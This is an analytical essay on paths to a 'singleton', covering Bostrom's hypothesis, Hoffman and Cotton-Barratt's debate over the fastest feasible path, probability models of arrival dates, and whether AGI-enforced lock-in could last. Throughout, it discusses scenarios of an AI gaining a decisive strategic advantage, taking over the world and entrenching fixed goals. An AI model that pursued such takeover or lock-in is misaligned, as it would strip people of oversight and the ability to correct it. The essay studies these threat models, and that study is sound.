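# Paths to a singleton: whether speed matters, which paths are feasible, and what an unused faster path changes

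## What a singleton is and what counts as a path to one

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and first applied it to world orders in informal remarks he published in 2002. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up those remarks and listed two powers the agency would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

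Under the definition, the agency can take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. It could also be a human mind copied to a computer and enhanced until it could take over the world. Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold basically the same values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code spreads until it is universal. Followers of the code must favour one another, so once enough people follow it and can check that others do too, outsiders do better by joining, and they join. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across all of world society.

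These last two examples stretch the word "agency" considerably. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a helpful test in its entry on singletons: humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. By that test, shared values would not be enough if the people who held them kept failing to act together.

World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one kind of singleton. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. A singleton could contain many independent people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could vote on its policy. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might wipe one out on coming to power. Bostrom thinks all these kinds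 of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

Conversely, a world government can fail to be a singleton. Suppose one government ruled every country on Earth while an independent colony on Mars had the means to attack it. The government would lack the first of Bostrom's powers, and no agency would have authority over both it and the colony. The colony matters because it is close enough to affect Earth. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they were too far apart to affect one another. A singleton is therefore always specific to a region, and better rockets could end one by bringing an independent rival within reach, even if the government kept control of Earth.

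### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. He first points to history, in which people have lived in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to, more recently, regional alliances and international bodies. If that trend continues, it ends in a single unit. He also expects some technologies to help, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and artificial intelligence. An agency with a large enough lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) could use it to stop others from catching up. Finally, people might come to want a singleton because they see no other way to solve certain problems.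 A catastrophe could speed this up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war.

The historical trend is probably the weakest of these grounds. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up, so whether political units are merging depends a good deal on which units one counts. Bostrom himself acknowledges that cryptography could make centralised control harder, and that people who thought a singleton would do more harm than good might successfully resist it.

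He also suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever, because its security technology could stop internal challengers from emerging. He states only part of the argument that follows from this. If he is right, a multipolar world has to avoid becoming a singleton in every century, because a singleton has to form only once. Suppose the hazard rate (the probability per year that a singleton forms, given that none has formed yet) is one in a thousand. The chance that one forms within a thousand years is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty over longer periods. The argument fails if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough, as it might if independent colonies spread so widely that no agency could ever bring them all under control. It also doesn't establish when a singleton would form, since "eventually" could mean next decade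 or in a million years.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could end arms races and steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody would want. It could prevent a scramble to colonise space, which would otherwise burn up the colonists' shared resources, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. It could also prevent the extreme inequality that might follow if one state or clique gained a decisive technology and kept the proceeds. That clique might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom thinks one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly, so how a singleton forms already matters here. The great danger is a bad singleton. When a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake or invade it, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. None of these remedies exists under a bad singleton. Bostrom also warns that some types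 of singleton would add bureaucracy, and that an attempt to create one by force, or to prevent one, could itself do great harm. The stakes look much the same in more recent writing on AI. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) argues that the prospect of a machine singleton makes the problem in some sense very simple, since everything then depends on whether people can give that one machine the right aims.

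### Multipolar worlds and decisive advantages

A singleton is usually contrasted with a multipolar world, in which several independent agents each control part of the resources and none rules the rest. Ben Hoffman's 2016 essay *Paths to singleton*, on how advanced AI might redistribute power, describes humanity's present situation as multipolar and potentially unstable. Scholars of international relations use "multipolar" more narrowly, for a world with three or more centres of power, and call a world with two "bipolar". The EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021) also records a looser use of "multipolar" that covers both. The looser use is the relevant one here, because a world with two superpowers also has no singleton.

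The boundary is harder to draw when agents cooperate. Suppose several powerful AIs with different goals agree to share power, and they build an overseer that can take over any of them but does nothing except enforce the agreement. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a scenario as multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world, and it is hard to say whether this case qualifies. By Bostrom's definition, it is a singleton if the agreement covers the major features of the world, since the overseer can then put down any threat to the agreement. Hoffman, who gives the example, concedes that the line is a bit blurry. The term "cooperative singleton" is useful for such cases, where parties that began with different goals form a singleton by agreement, without conquest.

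The central concept for paths that involve a conqueror is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from her online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The ability to destroy rivals is not sufficient either, because a state with enough missiles could ruin all its rivals and still be unable to govern them or survive their retaliation.

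Even a very capable technology is decisive only if one party can direct it as a unit. Grace observes that the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might own the copies and use them against each other.

In the discussion under Grace's summary, Joshua Fox offered the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests as a smaller-scale example, in which a few hundred men overthrew the Aztec empire and a few hundred more overthrew the Inca. Other readers objected that European diseases greatly helped the Spanish and that many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI would recruit allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. His answer seems right, since the definition includes technological "and other" advantages. But including these other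 advantages makes it hard to recognise a decisive advantage beforehand, since an observer who counted Spanish soldiers and guns in 1519 would not have predicted the result.

Grace's summary splits Bostrom's question into whether some project will attain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will then use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a human group to use it this way. Part of his reasoning, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* relays it, is that few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, while a machine that valued resources strictly in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent at even odds and would accept the bet at any better odds. So a government might have the means to dominate the world but not use them, out of caution or scruple, and the world would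 then stay multipolar however much stronger that government was than its rivals.

That gap is the front-runner's lead over the next rival, measured in time or in capability. The same lead in time can mean very different leads in capability. A project six months ahead of its rival is about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times more capable if it doubles every month. Grace reports Bostrom's observation that the leader in some historical technology races was between a few months and a few years ahead. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how much the leader can do before the others catch up.

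### Paths, and what "fast" can mean

A path to a singleton is a sequence of events and choices that leads from the present world to one. A path is distinct from both the type of singleton it leads to and the technology it involves. Different paths can lead to similar singletons; a world republic, for example, might grow out of treaties or out of a war. Likewise, paths that involve artificial intelligence can run through a secret project or an international agency. A feasible path is one that the world could follow to its end, though which paths qualify depends on the sense of "could". An unused path is one that the world could follow but does not, because nobody tries it or because somebody blocks it.

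A path to a singleton can be fast in two senses. It may have an early arrival date, which is the date at which it would produce a singleton, or a short transition duration, which is the time from when one party or body begins to rise to control until that rise is complete. A path whose transition begins in year *s* and lasts *d* years arrives in year *s* + *d*, so a path with a short transition can still arrive late if the transition starts late.

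Anyone who asks which path to a singleton is "fastest" has to say whether they mean the one with the shortest transition or the one that finishes first. Two invented paths show the difference. On the first, thirty years pass in ordinary research, and then one laboratory's machine takes control of the world within a week. On the second, a group of states starts to pool its powers now, and in twenty years it has drawn in or subdued everyone else. The first path has the shorter transition, one week instead of twenty years, but the second produces a singleton ten years sooner. If events followed the second path to its end, the laboratory's machine would never take control, because a singleton would already exist and could forbid the attempt.

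This problem has come up in arguments about AI takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a written debate, Yudkowsky (2021) disputed the researcher Paul Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means faster progress. Christiano reasoned that if the rise is gradual, AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because people use the weaker systems before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky replied that a correct graph would show the slow curve starting a little before the fast one peaks and reaching its own peak later. On his graph, the gradual rise begins first and finishes last, which is coherent, but "slow" and "fast" are poor words for it.

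Speed can also be measured against how quickly others can respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses speed in this sense when it warns that AI may force decisions on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for. If rivals need six months to notice a bid for control, agree on what to do and act, the laboratory's week is over before they have properly begun, while the pooling of states gives them time for forty successive responses. If automated defences can detect and counter a takeover within a day, the same week allows seven chances to stop the machine. Conversely, a twenty-year transition could be complete before its opponents were ready if it looked so much like ordinary trade and diplomacy that they needed twenty-five years to organise against it. Response times may also change between now and year thirty,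 so a transition that would succeed today could fail then, or the other way round.

In 2016 Hoffman claimed that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, because any established singleton would suppress later rivals. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the slower paths become relevant again if nobody pursues a fast and feasible path, or if somebody blocks it.

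## The argument that only the fastest feasible path matters

Hoffman made this claim almost in passing. His essay sorts rival forecasts of AI takeoff by the assumptions behind them, and a few lines near the start explain why anyone should want to know which path to a singleton is quickest. With the implicit steps written in, the argument goes like this:

1. An established singleton has a motive to suppress any other agent that might become as powerful as itself.
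2. It also has the means to do so.
3. Singletons are therefore always stable. A multipolar world can turn into a singleton, but a singleton never turns back into a multipolar world.
4. So only one singleton will ever form, and it will be the first to arrive.
5. So of all feasible paths to a singleton, only the fastest matters.

"Fastest" has to mean "earliest to arrive" here, whatever the length of the transition.

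Hoffman derives the motive by assuming that artificial agents act as though they had a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. He supposes that any such agent will gather resources and remove threats to what it wants, and a rival of similar power is an obvious threat. This is plausible for a machine that maximises something, but the definition of a singleton also includes world republics and shared moral codes. People under those arrangements might tolerate a rival they could have crushed, as Sweden tolerated Norway's departure from their union in 1905. Cotton-Barratt raised a related doubt about machines, that an agent's utility function might place value on not seizing control of the world. Hoffman agreed that this could make a large difference but thought it unlikely except as a strong safety measure, and his essay left AI safety aside.

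The premise about means is true almost by definition, because an agency that couldn't prevent threats to its supremacy would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But the definition only covers what an agency can do while it is a singleton, not whether it will still have that power in three hundred years. So the claim that singletons are permanently stable needs separate support. Hoffman also says in one place that singletons are "always stable" and in another that a singleton is only "overwhelmingly likely" to be a stable outcome, which leaves some chance of a fall.

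### Cotton-Barratt's objection and Hoffman's reply

Even if nothing ever topples the first singleton, the last step of the argument fails as Hoffman first wrote it. Cotton-Barratt pointed this out in a comment on the essay on 26 May 2016. He understood Hoffman to mean that the world needs to get a singleton only once, so faster paths pre-empt slower ones. He wrote that this reasoning supports focusing on the fastest *inevitable* path. If a path is fast and feasible but nobody pursues it, or somebody blocks it, slower paths seem relevant again. He asked whether he and Hoffman meant different things by "feasible".

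Suppose a state could build a weapon that would let it conquer the world by 2040, but its government does not want to. Suppose also that treaties would gradually unite the world by 2080. Conquest is the fastest path anyone could follow, but the world would unite through treaties instead.

Hoffman replied on 7 June that he had meant "feasible" to cover this point. How far it does depends on which sense of "could" the word is based on. (The heading above his original claim is about the fastest *likely* path, which is closer to what he needed.) He then made what he called a fairly narrow claim, that if X is faster than Y with the same initial allocation of resources, one can safely ignore Y until something impedes X.

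This version is much easier to defend but also much weaker. The phrase about resources could mean that X and Y each get the same money and people. In that case, we can infer little from X's greater speed about the real race, where backers differ. If X takes ten years and Y fifteen on equal budgets, and doubling a budget cuts the time by 40 per cent, then Y with twice the money takes nine years and wins. The phrase could also mean that both paths start from the same world, with its resources distributed as they actually are. That is the right comparison, but nobody can make it without knowing who will choose to spend those resources on what. Hoffman didn't say which he meant. It is also unclear whether "impeded" covers a path that nobody attempts, which was half of Cotton-Barratt's objection.

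The reply also works better for forecasting than for deciding what to do. A forecaster can set Y aside as long as nothing hinders X, but someone deciding whether to hinder X has to consider Y carefully, because they may get Y instead. Hoffman's own essay lists promoting a slower path as a possible effect of suppressing a leading project.

His claim fits best at the simplest of the three levels on which he analyses AI takeoff, where agents have no strategic foresight and chase short-term gains. These agents don't give up a profitable path out of scruple or block a rival for the sake of the long run. What will happen therefore differs little from what could happen, and the fastest feasible path is probably the one taken. The difference is larger at his other two levels, where agents look ahead.

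Cotton-Barratt also asked whether cooperative singletons belong in the race and, if so, whether their speed matters. They belong by the definition of a singleton, so their speed matters as much as any other singleton's. Hoffman expected agents without foresight to have little incentive to form a cooperative singleton, since someone has to commit resources up front to a system that keeps everyone cooperating.

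### Arrival dates, known and unknown

The fastest path determines the outcome if parties pursue several paths at once and the first singleton shuts out all the others. Let *t*ᵢ be the date at which path *i* would produce a singleton if no other path produced one first. The world then gets its singleton at the earliest of these dates, min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …), and gets whatever kind the fastest path leads to.

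Suppose three paths would produce a singleton in 2040, 2046 and 2060. Moving the last date forward to 2050 changes neither when the first singleton arrives nor which one it is, so in this setting Hoffman is right to ignore that path. The second-fastest path does matter if the fastest is delayed. A five-year delay to the fastest path postpones the singleton by five years, but a ten-year delay postpones it by only six, and the world ends up with a different singleton. The arrival date is also the minimum of the dates only for paths that somebody follows to the end. In these terms, Cotton-Barratt's complaint is that Hoffman took the minimum over too large a set.

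In reality nobody knows the dates. The simplest way to handle that is to give each path a constant hazard rate *r*ᵢ and to treat the paths as independent of one another. Let *R* be the sum of all the rates. The probability that no path has finished by time *t* is then e^(−*Rt*), and the probability that path *i* finishes in a short interval *dt* just afterwards is *r*ᵢ*dt*. Adding up *r*ᵢe^(−*Rt*)*dt* over all times gives the probability that path *i* comes first:

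*r*ᵢ / *R*

The average wait for a singleton of any kind is 1/*R*.

If two paths have arrival rates of 10 per cent and 3 per cent a year, they would take 10 years and 33 years on average, each considered alone. Yet the slower path has a 3-in-13 chance of coming first, or 23 per cent. The odds that the faster path arrives first are 10 to 3, and they stay the same however long the wait has been. If somebody makes the faster path much harder and cuts its rate to 1 per cent, the other path's chance of coming first rises to 3 in 4, and the average wait for the first singleton rises from 7.7 years to 25. The table adds what has happened after ten years, and a case in which somebody blocks the faster path completely.

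| Faster path's rate | Slower path's rate | Slower path comes first | Average wait | Slower path has won within 10 years | No singleton after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 23% | 7.7 years | 17% | 27% |
| 1% | 3% | 75% | 25 years | 25% | 67% |
| 0 | 3% | 100% | 33 years | 26% | 74% |

Most of the rise from 23 to 75 per cent comes after the first decade. Within that decade, the chance that the slower path has produced a singleton rises only from 17 to 25 per cent, because the path's own rate has not changed. The main effect in that decade is more time without any singleton, and a lot could happen in that time to change the rates again.

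The model also shows a problem with considering only the fastest path. Suppose the fastest path has a rate of 10 per cent a year and ten others have rates of 1.5 per cent each. The fastest is nearly seven times as quick as any other, but it comes first only 40 per cent of the time because the others have a combined rate of 15 per cent. It would be reasonable to ignore any one of the ten, but not all of them, since there is a 60 per cent chance that one of them comes first.

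Of any two paths, the one with the shorter average wait is more likely to arrive first if rates are constant, but not in general. Suppose path A will certainly take 20 years, while path B depends on a single scientific question. There is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is favourable and B takes 15 years; otherwise B takes 60. B's average is 33 years, much longer than A's, but B has a 60 per cent chance of arriving first. The average includes how late B is when it arrives second, but the length of that delay doesn't affect which path arrives first. Ordering paths by expected arrival date can therefore rank the path more likely to arrive first below the other.

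The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Cheaper computers or a richer world would bring several paths forward together, and a great war might set them all back. For example, the best forecasts might put one path 30 years away and another 40, each with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of ten years. If the two dates are independent, the 40-year path arrives first about 24 per cent of the time. If shared causes drive most of the uncertainty and the correlation is 0.8, that falls to about 6 per cent. Shared causes therefore help Hoffman's claim, because they shift all the dates without changing their order. Competition for the same researchers and money has the opposite effect when one path's gain is another's loss. At a correlation of −0.5, the 40-year path arrives first about 28 per cent of the time.

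Constant rates are a strong assumption, because they imply that a project is no closer to success after thirty years of work than on its first day. Most real paths have stages, and some can't be finished until somebody invents a missing part. Suppose the faster path in the table has a rate of zero during ten years of groundwork and 10 per cent a year after that, while the slower path has a rate of 3 per cent a year from the start. The faster path still takes less time on average, 20 years against 33, but the slower path's chance of finishing first rises from 23 to 43 per cent.

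It may also be uncertain whether a path can produce a singleton. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the faster path is impossible, the slower one comes first with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 3/13, or 54 per cent. If ten years then pass without a singleton, the probability that the faster path is possible falls from 60 to about 36 per cent. This matters for Hoffman's advice to ignore Y until X is impeded, because the case for ignoring Y has become much weaker even though nobody has impeded X.

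### Whether the first singleton would last

All these calculations end when the first singleton forms, because they assume it will last. But a small yearly chance accumulates over time, whether it is the chance of a singleton forming or of an existing one falling. A singleton with a one in a thousand chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. For a singleton to be permanent, its yearly chance of falling has to keep dropping quickly towards zero.

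The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. While freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its potential successors to them, which demoralises the successors, or fall dangerously far behind. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals. A singleton has no outside rivals by definition, so if machines could also solve succession, neither of Caplan's limits on how long a regime lasts would apply.

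The most detailed case that machines could do this is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as people can. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power could write a constitution of any complexity and train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. It could then put that AGI in charge of the country, or build every police and military machine to obey the constitution and block attempts to build disloyal machines. Copies of the AGI would be stored in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. Because the working copies would change as they learned, the original would be reloaded from time to time to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares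 this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of having a court interpret it as happens today.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains why such a system might avoid the problems that weakened earlier attempts to bind the future. People had to write their wishes down, which always loses something, and when they died they left the matter to successors who disagreed with them. An AGI has no natural lifespan. Digital error correction could keep its record of complex values intact indefinitely, and if its goals drifted, somebody could reset it to an earlier state. MacAskill adds that a regime able to design its citizens' preferences would hardly need surveillance, because it could make citizens who would never wish to rebel.

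Robin Hanson, whose model of space colonisation Bostrom cites, is the most persistent critic of this picture. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks whether a world government would keep renewing itself, as an open industry does, or decay. Large computer programs are among his best examples of decay. Programmers keep altering them to suit new hardware, customers and features, and these haphazard changes tie together parts that used to be separate. Each further change is then harder to make, until somebody rewrites the program from scratch. His other examples include laws, which become tangled in much the same way, and empires, which rise and fall.

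His evidence on age is mixed. One study he cites found that firms' death rate does not depend on their age, though older firms grow more slowly. Another, which he added in 2023, found that premodern states weakened with time. A singleton's yearly chance of collapse would stay constant if it aged like a firm and rise if it aged like a premodern state. For the singleton to be permanent, that chance would have to fall over time, which neither study found.

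But firms and ancient states all had competitors. Customers can leave a declining firm for a rival, and anyone is free to write a better program when an old one decays. A singleton could forbid its own replacement, so it might govern worse and worse for a very long time without losing power. Hanson himself counts it as a known drawback of global governance that weaker outside competition leaves rulers freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. But decay could also reach the police, the armed forces and the machines that watch for rebels. A state that nobody conquers can still break up from within, as Alexander's empire did when his generals divided it after his death.

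An empire run by copies of one machine could divide too, unless the copies cared more about the regime than about their own places in it. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same utility function will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. That holds for copies that all want the same state of the world, such as a constitution in force everywhere, but it is much less clear for copies that each want something for themselves. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was another Stalin, and suggests that this regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But the real Stalin wanted power for himself and killed many colleagues who might have taken it from him, so a Politburo full of his copies doesn't sound stable.

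A separate worry is that the agency could stay supreme while its aims change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on Overcoming Bias of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson objects that immortality gives neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are more or less immortal, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within a single life, and software rots even though it can in principle last for ever. None of these had a perfect copy of its original self to consult, which the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* provides. That would be a strong reply to Hanson if consulting the original were simple, but an AGI restored after five hundred years would know nothing of the world it had to judge. Whoever chose what to teach it could influence its verdict, and if nobody taught it, it would be applying rules to things it did not understand.

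How serious this is depends on how fast the world keeps changing. Software rots largely because its surroundings change, and MacAskill expects such change to end at "technological maturity", when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it could and new inventions no longer upset the existing order. He therefore thinks history's constant upheaval is poor evidence about the future, just as a roulette ball's wild motion doesn't show that it will never settle. The comparison shows that the upheaval could end, but gives no reason to think it will. A singleton that formed early would also have to survive every invention made before maturity, unless it stopped people from inventing things. MacAskill expects AGI to compress much of this period into years or decades, and his case is much weaker if the period takes centuries.

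MacAskill's own account is that a regime might get through a dangerous early period by using short-lived power to build longer-lived power. A world government that can count on ten years uses them to secure a further twenty, uses those to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how the risk changes from stage to stage. If the regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in every stage, it will certainly fall in the end, though the stages grow so quickly that it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting more than ten million years. If the chance of falling starts at 5 per cent and halves at every stage, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. So the mechanism can produce the falling risk that permanent rule requires. But plenty of dynasties have also had ten secure years in which to prepare for the next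 twenty and still fell, so MacAskill has to rely on new technology to change the outcome.

Distance could also end a singleton. MacAskill thinks that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, which he gives as a reason to expect the future to become fixed. But the same advantage would protect a colony that broke away from a singleton, and once one colony could hold out, the singleton would no longer be supreme within its region. A singleton that foresaw this might forbid anyone to settle other stars, or send only machines that share its goals. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the words "for ever", but it makes no practical difference to which path on Earth matters now.

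Hanson's view has moved somewhat. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later blog post, he concedes that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. He imagines one that adopts futarchy, his proposal that people should vote on goals and let betting markets choose the policies. If the goals were long-term measures that a collapsing civilisation could not meet, the markets might steer the government away from collapse. Futarchy is therefore a possible cure for rot, though no government has tried anything like it at this scale.

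Even writers who take lasting rule seriously are cautious about it. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, chose lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* describes a permanent totalitarian regime as not particularly likely, because its leaders would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from their citizens and the rest of the world. However, resistance from the rest of the world could only hinder a singleton from forming, since it would no longer exist afterward. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, which is a large effect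 but far from certainty.

A very long-lived singleton looks possible if machines with fixed goals run it, and much less likely if it depends on a line of human rulers. Nothing in this evidence supports the claim that singletons are always stable. The evidence also suggests that stability varies between singletons, so the first path to succeed could easily produce one that doesn't last.

### What slower paths gain if singletons can fall

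Hoffman's conclusion depends partly on the singleton's rule lasting and partly on its values lasting, and either can happen without the other. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, on which values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton *and* its values do not change. If the singleton lasts but its values change, the fastest path still shuts out the others, but the aims it started with may soon stop mattering. Values can also outlast a ruler. MacAskill points out that the American founders' liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries.

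The first singleton can even bring about the outcome that a slower path was heading towards. MacAskill allows that a global dictator might later cede power, although he thinks that people who get that far will usually want to entrench themselves. A conqueror might, for example, pre-empt a world republic that would have taken eighty years to build by treaty, then hand power to such a republic.

Now suppose that singletons do fall, each at a constant rate, and that the world then waits for the next one. For every year without a singleton, the world spends an average of *r* × *L* years under each kind, where *r* is the rate at which that kind arrives and *L* is its average lifetime. With the original rates of 10 and 3 per cent and a lifetime of 100 years for both kinds, that is ten years under the faster path's singleton and three under the slower path's. Over a long enough period, the faster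 kind rules 71 per cent of the time and the slower kind 21 per cent. If the slower path's singleton lasts 1,000 years, its three years become thirty. It then rules 73 per cent of the time and the faster kind 24 per cent, because lasting ten times as long more than makes up for arriving at about a third of the rate.

If the slower path's singleton is permanent and the faster one's still lasts only a century, the slower path is certain to prevail eventually. This takes about 370 years on average, by which time three or four singletons of the faster kind have formed and ended. The eventual outcome would be little comfort to anyone who lived under those earlier singletons, and people who care mainly about the next hundred years would still have good reason to concentrate on whichever path arrives first.

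This model favours slower paths because it assumes that a singleton leaves the world unchanged when it falls. The singleton might have killed everyone first, so that no second race would begin. It might leave behind a population that it had designed to want it back. Or it might leave instructions for repeating its rise, so that the next conqueror could take over sooner. If the faster path's rate triples to 30 per cent after the first fall, its hundred-year singletons and the thousand-year ones each rule about 49 per cent of the time from then on. But survivors who remembered how the first singleton rose might guard that path closely and lower its rate.

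## What makes a path feasible

When Hoffman told Cotton-Barratt that "feasible" was meant to cover unused paths, he was relying on a word with at least five relevant senses. A path to a singleton could be:

1. *Physically possible.* No law of logic or nature rules it out.
2. *Technically reachable.* Some series of steps leads there from the money, machines, skills and institutions that exist now.
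3. *Worth its cost to someone.* At least one party would gain more by following the path than it would spend or risk.
4. *Likely to succeed if tried.*
5. *Likely to be tried and to succeed.*

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but being worth its cost doesn't fit neatly into that order. A desperate dictator might think a one-in-twenty chance of ruling the world worth taking. A rich democracy might be almost certain to win a war of conquest that would benefit none of its people.

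The difference between the last two senses matters most here. Let *p* be the probability that a path would succeed if somebody tried it, and *q* the probability that somebody tries it. A path is likely to succeed if tried when *p* is high, but likely to be tried and to succeed only when *p* × *q* is high. For the state that could build a world-conquering weapon by 2040 but whose government doesn't want to, *p* might be 90 per cent and *q* 2 per cent. An attempt would then very probably work, but the chance of a conquest is only 1.8 per cent. Cotton-Barratt's word "inevitable" is close to the last sense but stronger, because it suggests that *p* × *q* is near 100 per cent.

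### What people cannot do and what they will not do

Political philosophers care about feasibility for a different reason. Many of them accept that people are obliged to do only what is feasible, so defining feasibility too strictly would excuse people from their duties, while defining it too loosely would require them to do the impossible.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying, which is the fourth sense on the list. They reject two simpler definitions. Bare possibility is too weak, since logic and physics don't stop a person with no medical training from performing successful brain surgery. Likelihood is too strong, since a lazy father could easily go to his daughter's hockey game on Saturday even if he will almost certainly stay in bed and miss it. Both outcomes are unlikely,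 but the surgery is unlikely because the person would fail, and the father's attendance is unlikely only because he won't try.

The main objection to the conditional test concerns people who are unable to try. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the debate, Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish. Someone is drowning among harmless jellyfish, and Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no prospect of his trying. The test counts the rescue as feasible, which many people think is wrong. A government might be in a similar position if its members had the means to conquer the world but felt such horror at the killing that none could give the order.

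One reply is to accept the result. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) distinguishes what people can't do, what they won't do, and what they "can't will", meaning what they can't bring themselves to do. On Estlund's account, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Someone who can't will an action may therefore still be able to do it. *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) gives the example of Messy Bill, who is too selfish to take his rubbish to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or illness, and Estlund thinks it would be silly of him to claim that his selfishness excuses him. Estlund adds that the excuse would be no better if every human being made it.

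Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, disagrees about the queue. If Bill's selfishness were part of human nature, nothing he could have done in the past would have cured it, so it would be far from obvious that he acts wrongly. But Southwood thinks such cases are extremely rare, because selfish people can change even though they seldom do.

This dispute is about blame, and it makes little difference to which singleton forms. Bill's rubbish stays in the road whether he can't take it out or won't, and a government that never attempts conquest leaves the slower paths open whatever its reason. Estlund is defending standards of justice, and he grants that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. The conditional test leaves out whether anyone will try, which a forecaster has to know before ignoring the slower paths. But the reason for a refusal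 helps predict how long it will last. A government that simply prefers not to conquer may change its mind after an election, while one that is deeply revolted by conquest might refuse for generations.

### Degrees of feasibility and the limits of resources

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They then distinguish binary from scalar feasibility, a distinction Silva (2019) sets out and defends in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. An outcome is either feasible or not in the binary sense, and only "hard" constraints, such as contradictions and laws of nature, can rule it out. Scalar feasibility is how likely an agent's action is to produce the outcome, given "soft" constraints as well. Soft constraints include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other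 people's motivation, but not the agent's own. Both kinds of feasibility can change with time. A person who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today, but she might after years of study.

The binary notion is too permissive to help much, since the laws of nature don't obviously forbid any of the usual paths to a singleton. The scalar notion is more useful because it lets us rank the paths.

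Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects to how this account divides the constraints. He argues that money, technology and institutional capacity also have hard limits, even if nobody can tell exactly where they lie. People also use the yes-or-no notion of feasibility for practical obstacles. When Goodluck Jonathan, then Nigeria's president, said that a 2017 start was not feasible for an African free-trade area, he meant that conditions on the continent would not be ready. Silva replies that a limit nobody can move was a hard constraint all along, and that plenty of soft ones remain. For example, the United States has the resources for a better healthcare system but faces political hostility that persuasion might overcome. Much of this disagreement is about labels, since both sides can accept that only some limits can be moved.

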